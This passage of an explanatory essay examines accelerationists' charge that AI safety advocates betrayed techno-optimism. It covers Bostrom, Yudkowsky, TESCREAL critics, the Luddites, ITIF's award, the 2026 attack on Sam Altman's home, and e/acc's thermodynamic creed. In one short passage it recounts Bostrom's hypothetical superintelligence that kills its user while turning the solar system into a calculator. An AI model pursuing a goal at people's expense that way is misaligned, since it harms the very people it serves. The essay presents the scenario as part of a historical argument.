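# The accelerationist charge that AI safety advocates betrayed techno-optimism

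## What are AI safety advocates accused of betraying?

Techno-optimism is the view that technology has been, and can remain, the main means of making human life much better. Since about 2015, and more loudly since 2022, some of its defenders have accused artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates of turning against it. These advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want technical or political precautions. Some of them want a pause in AI development, but many do not. Their accusers are accelerationists, who want AI development to be faster or at least unrestrained. The most visible accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022.

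Accelerationists make four charges against AI safety advocates. They call them Luddites, after the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. They say safety advocates cause deaths, because every year of delay holds back AI that could cure the sick. They also accuse them of wanting to put AI under the control of a small priestly class, and of demoralising society by teaching it to fear its own inventions.

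All four accusations sting more because many of the accused used to be among technology's keenest supporters, so accelerationists can see them as traitors rather than just opponents.

### How much techno-optimism commits a person to

The strong form of techno-optimism holds that more technology is always better, so any restraint is a loss. The modest form holds that technology can greatly improve life if people steer it. The philosopher John Danaher defended the modest form in "Techno-optimism: an analysis, an evaluation and a modest defence" (2022), which Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* later presented to general readers. Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He thinks the strong versions are hard to justify, partly because nobody can predict very well how technologies will develop or what they will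 do. He defends an optimism based on human agency, in which technology can bring progress if people build the right institutions around it.

One objection to Danaher's definition is that someone might firmly believe that technology will make the world much better but have no opinion on whether the good in the world outweighs the bad. It would be odd not to call that person a techno-optimist. On a simpler rival definition, someone is an optimist about a technology if they think its arrival is preferable to the status quo, after weighing its possible outcomes by how likely and how desirable each one is.

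When applied to one technology at a time, this version can class people as pessimists about a technology they think will probably turn out well, which bears directly on the dispute over AI. For example, someone who thinks an invention has about an 80% chance of doing net good and about a 20% chance of wiping out humankind is a pessimist about it.

So a person can be an optimist about vaccines, nuclear reactors and spaceflight and a pessimist about advanced AI without any change of principle. Still, AI safety advocates who put the chance of extinction anywhere near 20% cannot entirely reject the word "pessimist" where AI is concerned. The definition is also incomplete, because it only compares a technology's arrival with its absence, while much of the argument about AI is over whether it should arrive sooner or later, and with what safeguards.

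Caution about a single technology betrays only a strong form of techno-optimism, which is not what the word ordinarily means. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, an Oxford University Press textbook chapter, describes optimists as freely admitting that some technologies have turned out badly while holding that modern technology as a whole has brought enormous benefits. Most AI safety advocates could agree with that. The label may matter so much to both sides partly because techno-optimism and techno-pessimism "seem to be surprisingly little about technology", as Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political* puts it in describing the work of the Finnish researcher Johanna Ahola-Launonen.

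### Transhumanism and existential risk

Transhumanism goes a good deal further than techno-optimism, since it holds that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan says transhumanists hope for things like indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. Someone can be delighted with antibiotics and washing machines without wanting any of this. Transhumanism depends more on techno-optimism than the reverse. Danaher has argued, in a separate article on the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, that transhumanism needs a commitment to optimism, and even to utopianism, to be a compelling worldview.

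The idea of existential risk, which now sounds like a pessimist's idea, came out of this milieu. It owes its current use to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. Victims could recover from an "endurable" risk, while a "terminal" one would kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

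The bar for existential risk is so high that a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, would fall below it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that the bar is needlessly high because it puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, which answers part of the complaint but not the worry about where attention and money will go.

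For the charge of betrayal, the half of the definition about lost potential matters more than the half about extinction. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose.
- A crunch leaves humans alive but permanently unable to develop into "posthumanity".
- A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what would be possible and desirable.
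- A whimper is a posthuman civilisation that slowly loses the things we value.

In the paper that gave existential risk its modern meaning, Bostrom counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. One of the scenarios he classed as "crunches" was a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and stops such progress forever. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but added that they would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

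He anticipated the accelerationists' complaint about delay. He wrote that if we define a desirable future with special reference to people now alive, then a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be a major existential risk, since nearly all of those people would be dead by then. He called whether to define it that way a deep problem of value and did not try to settle it.

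He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no calculation for this and called it subjective.

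The first audiences for Bostrom's paper on existential risk were technology enthusiasts. Bostrom (2001) announced a draft in *Existential Risks*, a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists. He had presented the draft at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and planned to present it again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom told the Foresight Institute's readers that the point was not "to welter in gloom and doom". Beard and Torres, in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the study of existential risk into three waves and describe the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

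### Why the charge is betrayal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear that superhuman AI would kill everyone, made the most dramatic change of course. He began as an enthusiast for the Singularity, the moment when technology creates minds smarter than humans. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post to the Extropians mailing list, he recalled reading about the idea in Vernor Vinge's story "True Names" and knowing at once what he would do with the rest of his life. Two years earlier, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) had announced his "Staring Into The Singularity" to the list, along with its interim answer to the meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

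A few years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it passed human ability. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005. He hoped for "no interference from politicians", and wrote that supporters should be ready to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. In a bad case, he wrote, the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

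Yudkowsky's policy views have almost completely reversed since that document, which helps explain why accelerationists use such strong words. He now wants an indefinite halt to AI research, and Brennan notes that he has supported a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it.

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan was already, in large part, a plan to prevent human extinction. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted AI built quickly so that it would arrive first. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth. The AI was supposed to be powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and choose the next step. He later gave up the belief that a superhuman AI could safely be built in a hurry. Fear of extinction from technology was there from the start, as a reason for speed, so that fear can't be what makes someone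 a traitor.

The organisation Yudkowsky helped to start made the same turn. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When the institute gained charitable status, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly, and said it was already studying "Friendly AI", meaning ways to give a machine benevolent goals. Some years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement of machines that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965. The institute is now called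 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and no longer hopes to be the first to bring about the Singularity.

Very few AI safety advocates have a past like this. For the rest, the accusation is about loyalty to an industry. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, explains the grievance sympathetically. She writes that technologists have historically defended their right to build things. When the United States treated cryptographic code as a munition and controlled its export, technologists fought for the right to share it. Open-source programmers resisted limits on what others could do with their code. Then in March 2023 more than a thousand people, among them the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Builders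 were asking for restraint on their own work, and in Asparouhova's view that work had not yet caused any demonstrable harm.

The founders of e/acc found this timid and disheartening. One of them, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos, said a "mind virus" in large technology companies made engineers hate themselves, and that he wanted an ideology in which the builders were heroes. In this account, caution about AI is a symptom of shame left over from the public backlash against technology companies in the 2010s.

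Asparouhova suggests several reasons why technologists might have become cautious. The big laboratories may be seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit themselves. Engineers may tend to over-formalise social problems. A sluggish industry may enjoy feeling important enough to regulate. Some of these explanations may well be true of some people, but they all concern motive, and she never considers whether the signatories found the arguments for caution convincing. If they did, they changed their minds, and "betrayal" is a strange name for that unless members of the industry are obliged to approve of whatever it builds.

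### The critics who see one family

Some critics think the dispute is between people from closely related movements. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, according to *TESCREAL* from DAIR, Gebru's research institute. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians want humanity to settle space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman minds, and cosmists want much the same. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists are the community Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning and decisions. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

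In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than narrow abilities. They trace the ideas to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement and say that its racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among the people building AGI. They argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people evade accountability. They recommend that researchers work on defined tasks, for which it is possible to write safety protocols. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, also emphasizes the "undefined" uses of the system that the laboratories promise.

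The documents give this genealogy some support. Bostrom's 2002 paper, the founding text of the field, includes a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, in which he considers whether a civilisation could fail because its less intelligent members have more children. This is an old eugenic worry, though Bostrom immediately points out that IQ scores had been rising and judges natural genetic change too slow to matter. The passage doesn't show that the fear of misaligned machines depends on this worry, since the argument about the giant calculator would be the same without it.

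The technology writer Molly White reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she describes effective altruism and effective accelerationism as versions of the same Silicon Valley techno-utopianism. She says both assume that hugely powerful AI is close, have doctrines loose enough to justify nearly anything, and draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as algorithmic bias and poorly paid hidden labour. She objects to reporters who present the two camps as the whole debate, since there are "far more than two sides". Her evidence about motives consists mostly of striking cases, such as the fraud of the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, a £15 million Oxford manor for conferences, and the Malibu mansions of the investor Marc Andreessen. These cases don't tell us much about typical members of either camp, but her criticism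 of the coverage doesn't depend on them.

Accelerationists accuse AI safety advocates of abandoning the goal of a technological utopia. Gebru, Torres and White argue that safety advocates never gave up that goal. If so, the charge of betrayal is wrong, at least in its broadest form.

Brennan's reply to Gebru and Torres is the fullest, and it begins by conceding that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most outsiders would find startling. They agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, that AI is among the most important technologies in shaping it, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as a medieval peasant might see them. It would be correct and useful for the peasant to notice how much the parties have in common, such as elections and free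 criticism of rulers, but a mistake to conclude that they want the same things.

Brennan's main objection is that people can take part in a conversation without believing its premises. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Others work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Many people who work in technology, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of the seven doctrines. A common origin is therefore not enough to support Gebru and Torres's argument. Accelerationists, arguing from the opposing side, make the same mistake when they infer a common creed and conclude that safety advocates deserted it.

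Brennan also turns the charge of hostility to technology on Torres, who has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan acknowledges that Torres may have overstated their view. Taken literally, though, the statement fits the accelerationists' picture of a Luddite far better than anything in Bostrom's paper.

Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about facts. People who believe AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise want many of the same things from the future but disagree about whether anyone will survive the next machines to see it.

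## Why were people who worried about AI called Luddites?

The Luddites were English textile workers, and their revolt began in a trade that had used machines for about two hundred years. Knitters around Nottingham made stockings on frames, many of which they rented from hosiers, the merchants who gave them work. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, traces the first trouble to the village of Arnold in February and early March 1811, when knitters broke into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of the frames without smashing anything. They left the wires in local churches as "hostages" and offered to return them if the hosiers paid fair prices in cash rather than goods, hired men who had served apprenticeships, and stopped using large frames to make cheap "cut-up" stockings.

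The hosiers refused. On 11 March magistrates broke up a crowd of knitters in Nottingham market place, and that night some of the knitters went back to Arnold and destroyed about 60 frames. Petitioning had already failed for workers in the woollen trades. In 1809 Parliament had repealed a law that barred employers in those trades from hiring people without an apprenticeship, despite mass petitions against the change, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures.

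The Nottinghamshire Luddites were selective about what they broke. In November 1811 a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot, but the rest got in and destroyed every "wide" frame, which let employers replace men with cheaper female labour. They left the standard frames alone. Later that month Luddites began breaking standard frames too, where employers ran them at reduced wages or had women working them, which their modern admirers tend not to dwell on.

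In Griffin's view, machine-breakers were mostly fighting over what new technology did to their work and their standing, not opposing the technology as such. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The machine breakers*, distinguished wrecking that "implies no special hostility to machines as such", and simply put pressure on an employer, from wrecking aimed at the machine itself. He called the practice "collective bargaining by riot".

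That defence fits the Midlands better than the north. In Yorkshire the protesters were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, and they wanted to get rid of the shearing frames that did the same job. By the spring of 1812 they had wrecked most of the frames around Leeds outside the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them. In Lancashire the targets were power looms, and Griffin finds broader grievances against machinery there. The University of Cambridge (2012) described the Luddites simply as opponents of automated looms that unskilled workers could run. The claim that the Luddites weren't against technology is therefore about half right, because they didn't oppose technology in general but some of them did want to stop particular machines for good.

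Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Two Luddites died when armed defenders beat off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. The croppers then resolved to murder the owners of the large mills, and they assassinated one, William Horsfall. Harsh repression ended the organised movement, though isolated attacks and letters signed "General Ludd" continued until 1816.

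### From a name to an insult

General Ludd never existed. His name came from a Leicestershire idiom for a machine-breaker, after a Ned Lud who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Griffin says "Luddite" and "Luddism" are now "steeped in scorn" and used for people who unthinkingly refuse new technology or even the future.

The reasoning behind the scorn for Luddites is nearly as old as the Luddite movement. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett published "A Letter to the Luddites", in which he argued that there was no solid objection to machinery. He thought employers who saved on wages would spend the money on wages elsewhere, and that output would rise overall. By 1831 Cobbett had changed his mind, at least about threshing machines, and wanted labourers to thresh by hand.

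In everyday use, "Luddite" has two meanings, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. It can mean someone who is inept with technology, as when people call themselves Luddites because they can't find the emojis on their phone, or someone who rejects technology out of ignorance. Only the second meaning could apply to someone who worries about AI, and it is an odd description of people who build AI.

### The Luddite Award

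In June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants policy to speed up innovation, held a panel discussion called *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* in response to warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others. On 21 December it put "alarmists" about AI on the shortlist for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst obstruction of progress.

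ITIF (2015) explained that today's "neo-Luddites" carry bad ideas instead of sledgehammers, and that they want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". It listed ten nominees:

- alarmists who touted an artificial intelligence apocalypse
- advocates of a ban on "killer robots"
- US states that limited automatic licence-plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for siding with taxi drivers against car-sharing
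- the paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling
- California's governor, for vetoing radio-frequency chips in driving licences
- Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food
- Ohio and other places that banned red-light cameras

The AI alarmists had only voiced a worry, while nearly everyone else on this list had passed or vetoed a law, lobbied, or asked for a ban.

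The alarmists won a month-long public vote with 27 percent, and ITIF announced the result in January 2016. The vote was an open online poll, so the result reflects little more than the views of the people who took part. The choice was still a strange turn for Musk, since the main "winner" of the previous award had been the state governments that stopped his company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

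Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, gave an economic argument for the award. He thought AI would raise productivity, create jobs and push up wages. He said "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten policymakers and the public, making them less likely to support research, development and adoption. He argued that this would reduce public and private investment and leave society poorer. In its list of nominees, ITIF also blamed films including *Ex Machina* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, according to Silicon UK.

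Atkinson then took back much of the insult. He asked whether ITIF thought Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite and answered "No, of course not", since both were pioneers of science and technology. He said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including work to make it safe. He faulted Musk and Hawking instead for giving "aid and comfort" to other people's neo-Luddite impulses. This drops any claim about what they believed or wanted and leaves only a prediction, which could prove false, that their warnings would hold AI back.

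Some press coverage misreported who had won ITIF's award and why. ITIF (2015) had named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking under the AI apocalypse, and Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky under a separate entry for killer robots. Bolton (2016) wrote in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent, that the two men had won for warnings about AI and killer robots, and that ITIF had not named them directly. Sam Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, wrote that they headed the "alarmists" category because they had signed a July 2015 open letter, in which more than 1,000 researchers and public figures called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The weapons campaigners wanted to prohibit a technology, so the Luddite label fit them much better than it fit the winners.

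### The replies, and whether the warnings did any damage

The fullest reply came on Christmas Eve, while the vote was still open. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had both foreseen problems with superhuman machines. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) concluded that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were all Luddites, then "the word has lost its meaning".

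Their argument from Atkinson's own concern, that research would slow, is stronger than their list of famous names, since a great inventor can be wrong about a new invention. They argued that if researchers neglect safety and AI systems start to fail, public confidence will drop and research may slow. Their example was the "Flash Crash", a sudden stock market plunge that they attributed to a localised failure of control. They also noted that bans on biological and chemical weapons had not stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing.

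Other replies criticised the label itself. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity in February 2016, asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, were Luddites too. The article sympathised with ITIF's impatience over groundless scares, such as those about vaccines, but argued that the honest response was to show where a worry goes wrong. It also speculated that ITIF wanted to please the technology companies that provided most of its funding.

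In April 2016 the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack argued in WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* that scepticism about nuclear power had kept research into renewable energy alive, so caution had spread innovation rather than stifled it. Her example will not persuade many accelerationists, who tend to regard the fear of nuclear power as one of the worst mistakes of the last century.

Russell and Tegmark also tested Atkinson's prediction. They wrote that AI had attracted more investment than ever before during the two years in which the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk and others had just founded. Musk had also put $10 million into research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Leverhulme Foundation had followed with $15 million.

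Those figures stop at the end of 2015, but the next decade contradicted the prediction much more strongly. Investment in AI grew far beyond the sums people were discussing when ITIF gave out its prize. ChatGPT and its rivals gained hundreds of millions of users in the same years that warnings of extinction reached the front pages. By July 2026, The Wall Street Journal was describing Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated purpose, as the world's most valuable AI startup.

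None of this refutes Atkinson, because investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, and he was worried about public as well as private research money. But the effect he feared must have been small compared with other influences on funding, and fear of AI also attracted some of the money. OpenAI, for example, was founded partly because of that fear. This suggests that safety advocates' warnings helped to fund the race they now want to slow.

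Atkinson has a better case on public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that polls show most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future impact. But the paper attributed this mainly to more immediate worries, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships, which people can have without hearing about them from Hawking.

Russell and Tegmark's 2015 statement that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" became harder to defend in 2023, when Tegmark's own institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training. ITIF's "Luddite" label had been a poor fit for the people it was given to in 2015, but anyone who signed the 2023 letter was asking for a machine to stop. Their request was still closer to what the knitters of Arnold did with the jack-wires than to what "Luddite" now means, because they wanted work to halt until certain conditions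 were met and did not ask for anyone to smash anything. Russell has also become blunter. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he warned in February 2026 that the executives' contest could risk human extinction.

In June 2016, ITIF published a report on AI "myths" that it said were spreading faster than the technology was advancing (ITIF, 2016). The report urged policymakers to do everything possible to accelerate AI. It listed five myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make humans stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity (WRAL TechWire, 2016). Only the last of these fears concerns extinction, and critics such as Molly White now count algorithmic bias among the harms AI already does. By putting all five on one list, ITIF treated people with very different concerns as one anti-technology group.

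### The people who accept the name

Some of those critics have embraced the word. Gavin Mueller, who teaches new media at the University of Amsterdam, called his book *Breaking Things at Work: The Luddites Are Right About Why You Hate Your Job*. He told National Geographic, in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, that the Luddites took pride in their craft and objected to the poor quality of what the new machines made. The technology journalist Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the uprising as a fight over who would profit from machinery, and connects it to gig work and AI.

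These "new Luddites" mostly worry about wages, surveillance and the power of employers. They tend to be impatient with talk of superintelligence, which many of them regard as advertising for the companies that sell AI. Even if AI fizzled out, which would relieve safety advocates, the new Luddites would still be concerned about the people who had already lost their jobs to it.

Some safety advocates answer the insult "Luddite" by saying that the Luddites were right. That reading of history is mostly well founded, but it helps them less than it may seem to. The Luddite knitters could point to a wage cut or a wide knitting frame that had already arrived. People who fear human extinction are asking for restraint because of an event that has never happened, so they have to rely on argument more than the knitters did. Both the accelerationists who use the insult and the safety advocates who answer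 it this way blur this difference.

People still use "Luddite" as an insult. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, has used the word in describing the Antichrist.

### The charge that fear leads to violence

The real Luddites wrecked property and murdered a mill owner, so the comparison has always suggested that people who fear a machine will end up attacking someone. That suggestion became explicit in April 2026.

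Early on 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters shortly afterwards. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint described a document he was carrying that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say he wrote in it that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to lead by example.

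Federal prosecutors charged him with an attempted explosives offence and possessing an unregistered firearm, and alleged that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

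Critics of the safety movement linked its rhetoric to the violence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that the rhetoric of people who want AI paused or stopped had always had the potential to set off violence and that this no longer seemed merely theoretical, according to cash.ch's *Gewalt gegen Persönlichkeiten der KI-Branche*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real-world consequences. An OpenAI employee publicly disagreed, calling the violence terrible and unjustified but saying it was bad for debate "to lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'", as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*.

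The safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had the most to explain because the suspect had been on its public Discord server for about two years. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said he had posted 34 messages, held no role and attended no events. PauseAI's moderators had flagged one message as ambiguous and warned him. That message was apparently "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which appears in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He had also asked on the Discord channel of Stop AI, a separate group, whether he could talk about violence. Moderators there told him it would get him banned, and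 he did not come back.

Ball's argument deserves a serious answer, because if you tell enough people that a few named executives are about to kill everyone on Earth, it is not very surprising when someone takes it literally. The suspect's essays suggest that he did, and "A Eulogy for Man" praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. Whatever the suspect's mental state, the fear of extinction probably helped determine whom he attacked.

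But it doesn't follow that the fear is unfounded, or that people who hold it should keep quiet. Altman himself said after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking for calmer rhetoric. PauseAI answered that without an organised peaceful movement, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The history of the Luddites partly supports that argument, since frame-breaking followed years of failed petitions. But it also weakens the argument, because the weavers did have a peaceful option and turned to violence when it failed.

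The other threats of 2026 don't fit the extinction story neatly either. Within days of the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis politician who had backed a data-centre project. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft. Investigators have found no proven links between the suspects, but Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks "lone wolf" is the wrong description because they share an online ecosystem.

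Some experts also blame the optimists. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported their view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can itself create desperation. If careless talk about AI can push unstable people towards violence, then an executive who promises to put millions out of work and says nobody can stop it is also responsible for the effects of his words.

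## What does effective accelerationism claim, and whom does it call "decels"?

Accelerationists took the word "Luddite" from history and coined "decel", short for "decelerationist". The term spread with effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose founders use thermodynamics to argue that slowing technology down is wrong and base their advice about regulation on that argument.

### From a Twitter joke to a founding text

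Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Effective Accelerationism,' The AI-Inspired Ideology?* traces the earliest references to e/acc to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". One of them, Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and later admitted to The New Atlantis that his announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost". The name mocks effective altruism. NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* dates the quarrel between e/acc and "decels" to 2021, a year before the first known use of the name e/acc.

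The founders followed with newsletter posts that summer. In the first, they promised that "technocapital" would bring "the next evolution of consciousness" and wrote that its engine "cannot be stopped", a line Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*. On 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that admirers and critics have argued over since.

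Forbes published Verdon's real name on 1 December 2023, and Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023) complained that the magazine had done so against his wishes. Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google, runs Extropic, a start-up that aims to build AI hardware using thermodynamic effects, so the physics in his philosophy is close to the physics in his work.

He had little organisation behind him. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and went looking for allies, told Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven "forks", or sub-labels, by the end of 2023.

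### What comes from Nick Land

The idea that markets and technology form one self-driving process comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. He describes an Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", in which commerce and industry lock into a runaway process. Markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" while politics "tries to get a grip". In his account, humans don't steer this process, and it isn't for their benefit.

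According to the newsletter Ecstatic Integration, accelerationists in Land's tradition aim to liberate "What Technology Wants". Its author contrasts Land with transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to machines that are wiser and more spiritual than we are, and senses in Land something more like a hatred of the human condition.

Verdon and bayeslord credit Land, in a footnote to the *Notes*, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Breland's Mother Jones article *Merchants of Death* traces the movement to Land's writings but reports that its current proponents distance themselves from Land, who has far-right views. Their mood is also very different from his. For example, the founding post promised "abundance for every human alive".

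Some readers of Land think e/acc has kept very little of his work. XG (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, calls the movement "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026) contrasts the "tech bros" who treat accelerationism as a weapon with Land, who "glimpsed something much darker". XG is right about the politics, but e/acc starts its argument from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, which is unusual for free-market advocacy.

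### The argument, step by step

Verdon and bayeslord reason roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy, a measure of disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better.
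2. Life is matter that does it well. More copies capture more energy, so living things replicate and evolve. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, because a mind can find useful patterns in its surroundings without waiting for evolution.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources usually go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence.
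4. Populations adapt faster when their members differ more, so a civilisation should protect variety and experiment.
5. Central controllers suppress that variety, and they rely on crude models of a chaotic system, so they fail in the end.
6. People should help the process accelerate and should not try to slow it down.

The *Notes* end with a list of replies to "AGI alarmists", but they describe e/acc itself as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". "Faith" is a fair word, because each step of the argument needs more support than the previous one provides.

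### Does England's physics support the first step?

England's theory covers much less than "the universe". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, examines England's "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", the paper the *Notes* rely on. The essayist finds no mistake in the derivation, but the way e/acc uses it is a problem.

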